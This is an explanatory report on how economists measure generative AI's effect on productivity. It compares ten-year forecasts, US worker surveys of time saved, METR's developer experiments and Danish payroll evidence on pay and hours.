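# Measuring generative AI's effect on productivity: early evidence from workers, firms and national statistics

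## What has to be measured, and what the forecasts predicted

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material in response to requests in ordinary language. It reached a mass public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Economists soon asked whether it would raise productivity, the amount an economy produces from the labour and equipment it uses. Productivity growth largely determines how fast living standards can rise, and in most rich countries it has been slow since the early 1970s. Forecasts of how much generative AI will add to annual productivity growth range from about a tenth of a percentage point to nearly two points, and the highest would double the recent US rate.

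### Output per hour and where it comes from

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. It can rise because workers have more capital to work with, such as machines, buildings or software. Economists call that capital deepening. It can also rise because firms get more out of the labour and capital they already have. Total factor productivity, or TFP, captures this: it is output relative to labour and capital combined, and its growth is whatever more inputs do not explain. Growth accounting splits output growth into these contributions. For output per hour the basic equation is:

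labour productivity growth = TFP growth + capital share × growth of capital per hour

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly 0.4 in the United States. Suppose capital per hour grows by 3% a year and TFP by 0.8%. Capital deepening contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points, so labour productivity grows by 2%. Now suppose a boom in data centres pushes the growth of capital per hour to 4.5%. Labour productivity growth climbs to 2.6%, and TFP is growing no faster than before. An economist at the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, warns that building a new technology's infrastructure can lift labour productivity in just this mechanical way, while TFP usually takes longer to respond. (Sytsma also counts improvements in workers' skills separately; the shorter equation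 leaves them inside TFP.)

A rise in TFP leads to some capital deepening, because more productive firms find it worthwhile to invest. If capital eventually grows at the same rate as output, the equation rearranges to labour productivity growth = TFP growth ÷ labour share. With a labour share of 0.6, one percentage point of TFP growth implies about 1.7 points of labour productivity growth. Some forecasters report TFP growth and others labour productivity growth, so comparing their headline numbers directly introduces an error of that factor.

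It is even easier to confuse a higher level of productivity with a higher growth rate. If a tool makes every hour of work 10% more productive and takes ten years to spread, growth runs about one percentage point a year faster for that decade and then returns to its old rate. The economy stays 10% more productive than it would have been, but the gap stops widening. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the light bulb, which made work easier and safer but stopped adding to growth once every workplace had one. The paper contrasts it with the electric dynamo, which led factories to reorganise and kept improving, and with the microscope, which made research more efficient. Inventions like those can keep growth higher for much longer.

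In 2025, Baily and colleagues at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve found "substantial evidence" that generative AI has the traits of both the dynamo and the microscope. In the journal version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (spring 2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive". The ten-year forecasts below mostly leave out this possibility. They estimate how much AI will speed up existing work as it spreads, which is the light-bulb effect.

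### From one task to a whole economy

The forecasts drew on studies of single tasks. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, economists at MIT, gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing assignments typical of their jobs and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40% less time, and graders scored their work 18% higher. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer was introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34%, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The firm rolled the tool out in stages, and the researchers compared agents who already had it with agents who did not yet, so the study was not a randomised trial, although it is often listed as one.

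Results have varied a good deal since. In one early trial, programmers with an AI assistant finished a coding task 56% faster. In another, which Sytsma cites, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI on complex, realistic tasks but believed it had sped them up.

Even a solid productivity gain on one task becomes much smaller in the national accounts. In an invented but realistic example, an office worker spends a fifth of the week drafting and now drafts in 40% less time, which frees 8% of the week. If people in such jobs earn a tenth of the country's wages, the freed time is worth 0.8% of all labour. If half of that time then goes on checking the drafts and waiting for colleagues to approve them, the gain is 0.4%, one hundredth of the original 40% saving. Similarly, Sytsma notes that improvements at individual companies raise economy-wide TFP only if they spread, or if labour and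 capital move towards the companies that made them.

The economist Charles Hulten supplied the rule for doing this sum across a whole economy in 1978. Hulten's theorem holds that small cost savings raise aggregate TFP by the saving on each task times that task's share of the economy:

aggregate TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (share of the economy × cost saving)

In competitive markets, a task's cost reflects the value of the labour and capital it uses. If the cost of a task that makes up 2% of the economy falls by 10%, resources worth 0.2% of the economy become free for other uses. Firms will then move workers and prices will shift, but these adjustments barely change the total gain unless the saving is large. They can then change it a lot, which matters for some of the forecasts below.

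### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low forecast applies the theorem directly. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reaches it in five steps:

1. AI could affect 19.9% of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages. The figure rests on earlier ratings of which tasks in each occupation language models could speed up.
2. Firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those exposed tasks within ten years. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks.
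3. On those tasks AI saves 27% of labour costs, the average of Noy and Zhang's 40% and the 14% from customer support.
4. Labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks, so total costs there fall by 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%.
5. The TFP gain is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66%.

That 0.66% is the gain over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, thinks even this is probably too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. When he allows for harder tasks, his estimate falls to 0.53%.

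The 23% is the weakest estimate in the calculation. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, where a firm often had to pay for a system tailored to each job. Using a chatbot costs far less. The 27% is the average from two studies of tools from 2023 or earlier. The calculation also leaves out any boost to science or to the invention of new products, which Acemoglu does not expect to matter much within ten years.

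### The same arithmetic with other inputs

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel responded to Acemoglu in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). They kept his formula but replaced the inputs with a range of other published estimates, arguing among other things that falling computing costs will make many more tasks worth automating. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. If 60% of tasks are exposed to AI and 80% of those become profitable to automate, Acemoglu's 14.4% cost saving yields a TFP gain of 6.9% over ten years, close to their median rate.

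Goldman Sachs had published a higher figure before either paper. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), its economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of current US work tasks. They put the gain at about 1.5 percentage points of annual labour productivity growth over ten years. The ten years start only once adoption is widespread, so the forecast has no fixed end date and is hard to prove wrong early.

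In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried to use records of actual use in place of experiments. Its researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations from its chat service and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it had taken the user with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that the time saving was 80%. The researchers weighted each task by its share of working time and each occupation by its share of US wages. They counted no gain for tasks absent from the sample, and assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI of that quality within ten years. The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, or about 1.1 points of TFP growth.

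An 80% saving is well above anything in the trials, and there are reasons to distrust it. Claude had no data on the time people spent checking and repairing its work after the conversation ended. People also tend to use it for jobs it does well, but the calculation applies the saving to every instance of a task. Anthropic tested the time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with tracked completion times. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers had (a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.50), though it tended to overestimate the short ones. This result supports using the estimates to compare tasks, but it is much weaker evidence for the 80% saving.

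Two months later, Anthropic lowered its own estimate from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for chat users and 1.0 for traffic through the programming interface, which mostly serves businesses. In its January report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) discounted the time savings by the chance that Claude had completed the task, which was about two in three for college-level work on the chat service. Claude again judged whether it had succeeded.

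The full report then accounted for bottlenecks. Suppose a job splits evenly between a task that AI speeds up fivefold and one it does not affect. Under the original formula, output per hour rises by 124%, because the formula assumes workers can make up for less of one task with more of the other. If the job needs both in fixed proportions, as a teacher needs both a lesson plan and the lesson, output per hour rises by only 67%. When Anthropic assumed that tasks within a job are hard to substitute for one another, and also discounted for failures, the estimate fell to 0.8 points for chat and 0.6 for business traffic. Assuming easy substitution, with no discount for failures, raised it to between 2.2 and 2.6. The report tested several assumptions about how easily tasks substitute for one another but did not measure it.

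The table shows the forecasts as percentage points added to annual labour productivity growth over ten years. TFP figures are divided by a labour share of 0.6 to convert them to this measure.

| Forecast | As published | Points a year | Output per hour after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP up 0.66% over ten years | 0.1 | 1% higher |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | TFP growth up 0.68 points a year | 1.1 | 12% higher |
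| Goldman Sachs | Labour productivity growth up 1.5 points a year | 1.5 | 16% higher |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Labour productivity growth up 1.8 points a year | 1.8 | 20% higher |
| Anthropic, January 2026, less failures | Labour productivity growth up 1.0 to 1.2 points a year | 1.0–1.2 | 10–13% higher |
| Anthropic, January 2026, less failures and bottlenecks | Labour productivity growth up 0.6 to 0.8 points a year | 0.6–0.8 | 6–8% higher |

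Anthropic's first estimate is about sixteen times Acemoglu's, and most of that gap comes from the assumed saving. Acemoglu's 27% enters the formula as 0.27. Anthropic's 80% is a fivefold speed-up, which enters as the natural logarithm of five, or 1.6, six times as much. Using the logarithm assumes that people keep spending the same share of the week on the faster task and that there is demand for everything extra they produce. The amount of work affected explains less of the gap. The 1.8-point estimate implies that Anthropic's tasks make up roughly 11% of US wages, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks.

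Exposure matters more in the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and the other two, but Baily and colleagues cite 2026 research showing that measures of exposure vary widely with the assumptions behind them.

Anthropic's economists have since built a separate model, which does not update the 1.8 figure. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) trace what different paths of AI capability would mean for the US economy up to 2030. Brown (2026) reports in *How AI might reshape the economy* that AI handles 4% of tasks in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one. GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. These figures measure total output over about four years, so they do not belong in the table. Unemployment also nears 12% in the extreme scenario, so output per hour would rise by more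 than GDP. The modest scenario adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth each year, several times Acemoglu's pace, but Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes an effect of that size as hard to see in macroeconomic data.

Four years after ChatGPT's release, it is too early to judge a ten-year forecast, but its inputs can already be checked against evidence. Such forecasts depend mainly on three quantities: how much of the economy's work AI affects, how much time or cost it saves on that work, and how much of that saving becomes output. Workers can report on the first two, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis have used such reports to make an economy-wide estimate. The third has to be measured from payrolls, company accounts and national statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds only a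 small effect so far in the US statistics. This third quantity also gets the least scrutiny in the forecasts, since Acemoglu and Anthropic both assume that none of the saved time is wasted.

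## From workers' reported time savings to an economy-wide estimate

Researchers can estimate how much time generative AI saves across the economy by asking workers how much it saves them and scaling up their answers. Bick, Blandin and Deming did this for the United States in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). In a February 2025 revision, they calculated that by November 2024 the technology could already have raised productivity by 1.1%. They have kept running the survey, and by mid-2026 the time savings workers reported had grown by about half.

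### Whom to ask

The answers come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020. It has covered generative AI every quarter since August 2024, with about 5,000 responses each time. The survey company Qualtrics recruits respondents from a panel of about 15 million people who have signed up to take surveys for small payments. The panel is not a random sample, so Qualtrics invites people in proportions that match the population by age, sex, education, income and other traits. The economists then weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the government's main household survey of the labour market. They also copy many of their questions word for word from that survey.

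People who take online surveys might still be keener on new technology than other people, but two comparisons suggest this is not a large problem. A survey with a different online panel in December 2024 found that 27.1% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 26.5% in the Real-Time Population Survey. The Pew Research Center, which sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access, found that 27% of working-age adults had tried ChatGPT by February 2024. Bick and colleagues found a figure of 29% some months later.

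Other surveys of AI use give very different rates. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three from late 2025:

| Survey | Who answers | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
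| Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Share of the workforce at firms that use AI | 78% |

Most of the gap probably arises because some surveys count firms and others count workers. Suppose an economy has nine shops with ten workers each and one company with 110 workers. If only the company uses AI, and 80 of its staff use it themselves, then one firm in ten has adopted AI, but 55% of workers have an employer that uses it and 40% use it themselves. US employment is even more concentrated than in this example. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ about 27% of workers, while the largest 1% or so employ more than half. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI.

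The wording of survey questions also affects how many firms report using AI. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. A builder whose office staff drafted emails with ChatGPT could reasonably answer no. The bureau now asks about use in any business function. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a European survey covering both kinds of use, five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it for production. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, and that some employees use it without telling their managers.

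Surveys of workers are better than surveys of firms for estimating time savings, because a firm that reports using AI may have one employee using it or a thousand. But workers can report only the use they notice. Someone who accepts automatic writing suggestions in an email program may not think of that as generative AI.

### From hours saved to output

The economists remind each person who used generative AI for work in the past week how many hours they worked. They then ask how many more hours the same work would have taken without AI. The possible answers are less than one hour, one, two, three, four, or more than four. They count everyone who did not use AI as saving zero hours.

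In November 2024 a third of users reported saving an hour or less, and a fifth reported four hours or more. On average users saved 5.4% of their working time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. About a quarter of workers used generative AI for their jobs, so the average saving across all workers was 1.4%.

To turn hours into output, Bick and colleagues use a standard production function, Y = AK^α L^(1−α). Y is output, A is TFP, K is capital, α is the capital share, and L is labour, with each worker's hours counted in proportion to how productive they are. The model treats a worker who saves two hours in a 40-hour week as if they had worked 42. If TFP, capital and actual hours stay the same, the gain is:

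ΔY/Y ≈ (1 − α) × (Σ sᵢwᵢ ÷ Σ ℓᵢwᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the number of hours worker i saved, ℓᵢ the number they worked, and wᵢ their wage relative to the average. The formula weights hours by wages because, in a competitive labour market, wages reflect how much a worker's hour produces. An hour saved by someone who earns $60 an hour therefore counts three times as much as one saved by someone who earns $20. AI users earn more than average, so weighting by wages raises the saving from 1.4% to 1.9%.

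The remaining factor, 1 − α, is labour's share of costs. Extra labour with the same buildings and equipment raises output less than proportionally. The economists use a share of 0.57, from the 2024 version of Acemoglu's paper, and 0.57 × 1.9% gives the 1.1%.

The 1.1% is the gain before firms adjust their investment. If capital eventually grew in step with output, output per hour would rise by the full 1.9%. The 1.1% is also the figure to compare with forecasts of TFP. The model counts the saved hours as extra labour, but official statistics record only hours actually worked, so the whole 1.1% would appear in those statistics as higher TFP.

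The survey also yields an estimate of the productivity gain per assisted hour, an hour in which someone uses generative AI. Respondents said how many days they had used it and roughly how long each day, in ranges such as 15 minutes to an hour. Because these ranges are broad, assisted hours could have been anywhere from 1.3% to 5.4% of all work hours. The economists took the midpoint for each worker and weighted by wages, which gave 5.7% because high earners use AI more. Dividing 1.9 by 5.7 gives a gain of 33%, meaning that an hour with AI produced as much as an hour and twenty minutes without it.

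Bick and colleagues note that 33% is close to the 27% average from several randomised experiments. The match is weaker support than it appears, because the estimate depends on how it is calculated. Without the wage weights, the same answers imply a gain of 26% per assisted hour if people's use was at the top of the range, and more than 100% if it was at the bottom. In the 2024 data, in occupations where workers spent ten percentage points more of their time using AI, they saved only 1.7 points more, or 17% per assisted hour. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) reports 35% for the same comparison with 2025 data.

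The experiments' results also conflict with one another. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which product managers saved time on the simpler edits to a social media app's screens. Professional designers saved time only on the most complex edit, and their overall saving was not statistically significant.

### The comparison with Acemoglu

Acemoglu's forecast has the same structure, and Bick and colleagues set the two calculations side by side:

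- Acemoglu: 4.6% of work × 27% saving × 0.57 = 0.7%
- Bick and colleagues: 5.7% of work × 33% saving × 0.57 = 1.1%

Using Acemoglu's 27% instead of their 33% lowers their estimate to 0.9%. The remaining 0.2 points of the difference come from their larger share of work. The two shares measure slightly different things, since Acemoglu's covers tasks that firms will find profitable to hand to AI and theirs covers hours in which people were using it.

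The larger difference is timing. Acemoglu expects the gain he estimates to build up over ten years. If the workers' answers are right and they spend all the saved time on more work, the US economy exceeded that gain within two years of ChatGPT's release.

### The estimates since 2024

Bick and colleagues later changed the order of their survey questions and revised their 2024 results, according to a notice on the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). They now estimate that 27% of workers used generative AI for work in a given week in late 2024, rather than the 23% they first reported. The new order therefore raised measured use by four percentage points, about as much as use has grown in a typical half-year since. The estimate of time saved stayed at 1.4% of all hours.

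Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) updated the figures that November in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* and launched a public tracker of AI use and time savings by industry and occupation. Pooling the surveys from early 2025, they estimated that AI saved 1.6% of all work hours, which implies a productivity gain of up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, according to Vistage, a business coaching company. A newer and still preliminary model gives a similar result. In it, workers choose how to divide their time between routine tasks that AI can do and tasks it cannot. The estimated gain is 2.0%, or 1.2% after adjusting for labour's share, and computing and management jobs account for a third of the gain.

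The tracker's quarterly figures are in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the saving rises from 1.4% of all work hours in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 2.0% a year later and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. In that last quarter, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the past week and 6.3% of all work hours were assisted hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* If the 2.2% translates into output at the same rate as the earlier figures, the potential productivity gain is now about 1.7%.

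A separate survey supports the reported level of time savings. In January and February 2026, Bick, Blandin and colleagues put similar questions to about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries, drawn from another company's panel. US workers reported saving 2.3% of all hours, and workers in the six European countries reported saving between 1.0% and 1.8%. This makes it unlikely that the Qualtrics panel is unusual, but it does not test whether people can judge the time they save.

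Dividing 2.2 by 6.3 gives a saving of about 35% per assisted hour, close to the 2024 figure. Most of the growth in time saved has therefore come from more people using AI. The saving per hour hardly changed, which is surprising because AI models improved greatly over the same period. One possible reason is that the highest answer workers could choose was "more than four" hours. Someone whose saving rose from five hours a week to fifteen would give the same answer both times.

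In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe current use as widespread but shallow. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. More than 20% of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% use it in only one in six. The task with the highest rate is reading documents to gather technical information, for which 61% of the people who do it use AI. Among those who use AI at work, average weekly hours of use have been flat since late 2024.

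Most forecasts start from the share of tasks that AI could speed up, but in almost every such task, many people still work without it. When economists put a widely used measure of AI's potential into a preliminary model, along with higher AI productivity, AI took up 34% of work time and productivity rose by 27%. With actual use in 2025, AI took up 5% of work time and productivity rose by 2%. The gap could narrow, since people who have learned to use AI for one task tend to start using it for others.

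### How well people judge the time they save

All these estimates rest on people's guesses about how long a week's work would have taken without AI. The best-known evidence against relying on such guesses comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source software developers. They chose 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for.

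Fortune reports that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks with AI took 19% longer. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the developers still believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%. A gain of 33% per assisted hour means a task takes 25% less time, so if the whole workforce misjudged its time savings by as much as these developers did, the national gain would become a loss.

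There is little reason to assume an error of that size everywhere. The sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and the participants knew their code so well that AI could help them less. People can also underestimate their gains. Programmers in the early trial finished a standard task 56% faster with an AI assistant but estimated their gain at only about 35%.

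METR's later work also suggests that the slowdown finding is out of date. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR does not trust the results. The original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, because the experiment lost the developers and tasks that AI would have sped up most. It had also cut pay from $150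 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

A November 2026 pilot avoided the problem by giving everyone the same task and an AI model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The pilot did not measure the gain over working without AI, but it does show that any estimate of time saved on such work can quickly become outdated.

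The national survey has a more basic flaw, which is that workers cannot report losing time to AI. The lowest answer is less than one additional hour, so a worker whom AI slowed down is counted as having saved little or no time. This raises the average, while the cap on the highest answer lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The rise from 1.4% to 2.2% is more reliable than either figure because the economists asked the same question both times, although workers' enthusiasm may have changed in between.

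### What happens to the saved time

Even if workers report their time savings accurately, the estimate is only of a potential gain, because the model assumes that they spend every saved hour on more of the same job. Bick and colleagues point out that workers may instead take the time as leisure at work, particularly if their employer does not know they use AI. This would make them better off but would not raise output. If half the saved time went to leisure, the estimated gain would fall from 1.1% to about 0.6%. When the economists made their first estimate, only 5.4% of firms formally used generative AI, according to the Census figure available to them. Far more employers now know that their workers use it, but an employer can buy AI tools for its staff without expecting more work from them.

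People may also fill the time they save with less important work. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the question's wording, 1.4 to 2 times for value. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but is not very important to the project. Few of the people METR emailed replied, and the respondents were mostly software engineers, researchers and academics. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

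The Real-Time Population Survey asks the question about speed. Someone who built such a dashboard might truthfully answer that last week's work would have taken four more hours without AI, even though they would never have built the dashboard without it. Epoch AI, a research institute, makes the same point about its own estimates for software engineers. Without AI, the engineers would build less or build something different, so the time needed to reproduce their output by hand overstates the gain.

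Changes in quality can bias the estimate in either direction. The question is about the same amount of work, so the answers leave out the benefit when AI makes a report clearer and the harm when it adds mistakes. Some developers in METR's study said the quality of their code, or how much documentation and testing they did, depended on whether they could use AI.

Survey estimates can also miss time spent checking AI's output. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) notes that METR attributed part of the 2025 slowdown to reviewing and correcting AI's suggestions, and *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites other experiments in which developers spent considerable time on verification. In principle, users subtract their own checking time when they estimate how much time they saved, but they have no reason to subtract anyone else's. If AI saves an analyst two hours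 on a report, but two colleagues who do not use AI each spend an extra half hour finding its errors, the team has saved one hour. The survey would record two, because it counts the savings of people who do not use AI as zero.

Workers' reports alone cannot show how much of the saved time turns into output. Economists in Denmark have linked workers' reported time savings to payroll records.

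## Checking reported gains against payroll records and company results

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, matched survey answers from about 25,000 Danish workers to monthly records of their pay and hours. Workers who used AI chatbots said they saved time, but since ChatGPT's release their pay and hours had changed no differently from those of similar workers who did not use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, added six months of data and found the same. This is weaker evidence against a productivity gain than it may seem, because pay usually rises by only a fraction of any increase in a worker's output.

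### Pay before and after ChatGPT

The surveys went out in late 2023 and late 2024 to people in 11 occupations where chatbots can speed up at least one task: teachers, journalists, accountants, software developers, lawyers, office clerks, and workers in marketing, HR, IT support, customer support and financial advice. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers each time, through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 25,000 completed each survey, and those in the 2024 round came from 7,000 workplaces. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, so the economists randomly varied the reward for participating to check whether reluctant participants gave different answers, and found that they did not.

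Chatbot users earn more than other people in the same occupation of the same age, sex and experience. In the 2026 version, the difference is about 9% for users whose employers encourage chatbots and 4% for other users. Payroll records show that the same people already earned that much more before ChatGPT. Without those earlier records, a single survey could make it look as if chatbots had raised their pay.

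Difference-in-differences removes such a pre-existing gap by comparing changes instead of levels:

effect = change in adopters' pay since November 2022 − change in non-adopters' pay over the same period

Suppose adopters' monthly pay rose from 40,000 to 42,000 kroner while non-adopters' pay rose from 37,000 to 38,850. Both groups gained 5%, so the estimated effect is zero, although adopters still earn more.

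The method assumes that without chatbots, pay in both groups would have grown at the same rate. Adopters' pay was already growing slightly faster before November 2022, so the economists' main estimates subtract that earlier trend. In the 2025 version, which has pay data up to June 2024, these estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. The 2026 version, which has data up to December 2024, rules out only effects larger than 2%. Despite the extra data, its estimates are probably less precise because it estimates each year separately and compares users only with non-users whose employers do not encourage chatbots.

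Something else in workers' careers might affect both their choice to use a chatbot and their pay, so the economists also compared workers by their employers' chatbot policies. Among otherwise similar workers, those whose employers encouraged chatbots were 36 percentage points more likely to use them, but their pay had not grown any faster. This check could easily miss a small effect, because if chatbots raised users' pay by 1%, a 36-point difference in use would raise the encouraged group's average pay by less than 0.4% relative to the other group's.

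The economists found no effect on pay even among people who used chatbots daily, had started by late 2023 or reported saving more than an hour on each day of use. Employers also did not produce the same output with fewer people. Total employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed no differently from employment elsewhere, and the estimates again rule out effects above 2%. Jobs for people aged 22 to 25 declined in several of the 11 occupations, but not by more at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

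### Why users save less time than in the trials

Users in the 2024 survey reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours. The randomised trials in some of the same occupations often found gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons for the gap:

- **Infrequent use.** The typical user turned to a chatbot only every third or fourth day. On those days people saved about 25 minutes, or 6–7% of their hours by the economists' estimate.
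- **Less suitable work.** The trials covered occupations such as customer support, marketing and software development, where the Danish survey also found the largest savings. Teachers, accountants and financial advisers saved about half as much.
- **Little support from employers.** Marketing professionals whose employers encouraged chatbots saved 6.8% of their hours. Teachers whose schools did not encourage them saved 0.6%.

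People who choose to use a chatbot should, if anything, benefit more than the average trial participant, which makes the small savings more striking.

The Danish figure is also about half the 5.4% that Bick and colleagues found among US users in the same period. Different definitions of a user probably explain part of the gap. The US figure covers people who used generative AI for work in the past week, while the Danish one includes anyone who had ever used a chatbot for work.

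The two surveys differ much more on the saving per hour of use. Danish users spent 2.2% of their working hours using chatbots, so they saved more time than they spent, while the US answers imply a saving of only about a third of each assisted hour. The reason may be that people count their time using a chatbot differently. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, participants with ChatGPT spent about three minutes before pasting in a large block of text and another 14 minutes editing it. Someone who counts only the first three minutes as time using ChatGPT will report a far larger saving per hour of use than someone who counts all 17. The total time saved is therefore safer to compare than the saving per assisted hour.

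### How much of a gain could go unnoticed in pay

Whether a 2.8% saving would show up in the payroll records depends on pass-through, the share of a worker's productivity gain that becomes higher pay. In a perfectly competitive labour market, workers would receive the full value of their own productivity gains. In practice, they receive much less. Balke and Lamadon (2022), whom Humlum and Vestergaard cite, estimated from Swedish records that workers receive about 26% of a change in their own productivity and 10% of a change affecting their whole firm.

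The table shows what a 2.8% gain would do to users' pay at different rates of pass-through.

| Pass-through | Rise in pay | Ruled out by the 2025 version? | Ruled out by the 2026 version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 1.4% | Yes | No |
| 26% | 0.7% | No | No |
| 10% | 0.28% | No | No |

If the reported savings are real, the 2025 estimates imply that pass-through was below about 36%, and the 2026 estimates imply that it was below about 71%. Ordinary pass-through would fall within both limits, so the payroll records are just as consistent with a real gain of 2.8% as with no gain at all.

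The 2025 version also gives a much lower estimate of pass-through, 3–7%, but this relies on workers' own reports. The survey asked whether chatbots had affected their earnings and, if so, by how much. About 97% said there had been no effect, and the economists compared the answers with the time each person reported saving. In a footnote, they say the payroll data are too imprecise to detect pass-through of this size. The answers do suggest that people weren't simply exaggerating everything about chatbots, since more of them would then probably have claimed a pay rise.

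Pay may be flat because wages adjust slowly, especially under collective agreements. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that they found no systematic difference between teachers, whose pay is set centrally, and software developers and marketing professionals, who mostly negotiate their own. Individual pay in the sample also moves a great deal, with a standard deviation of earnings changes among similar workers of about 30 percentage points by December 2024. But the estimates for single occupations in the 2025 version of their paper generally rule out only effects above 6%, so they could easily miss a modest difference between teachers and developers.

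Employers may also have had no reason to pay more, since many people started using chatbots without their managers' involvement. Some workers may value easier work enough to accept the same pay. Time saved on one task does not necessarily make a worker more productive at the next one.

Chatbots could also have changed pay for everyone in an occupation, and a comparison of users with non-users would miss such a change. Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign of this. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots fared the same as non-users elsewhere, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. The 11 occupations' combined share of all hours and earnings in Denmark also held steady at 20%. The economists add that adopting firms would normally affect other workers by changing their own hiring or pay, and these firms had changed neither. That argument does not cover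 firms that stopped hiring because they expected to use AI later, but if many firms had done so, the occupations' share of national hours should have fallen.

The larger limitation is that the study measures pay and hours, not output. Its financial data on firms end in 2022, so it cannot show whether employers that adopted chatbots sold more, earned higher profits or cut prices. The pay data end in December 2024, before AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own were widely used. A programmer who now hands a day's work to an agent may save far more than the 25 minutes chatbot users reported.

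### New tasks and new occupations

The surveys also asked what people did with the time they saved, a question Bick and colleagues could not answer. In the 2026 version, 85% of users said they spent at least some of that time on other tasks. Fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure time, although people may be reluctant to admit this in a survey from the national statistics office. If the answers are accurate, leisure explains little of the gap between time saved and output.

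Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8% of those whose employers had no initiative. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as marketing copy. Another 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about a quarter involved fitting chatbots into existing work.

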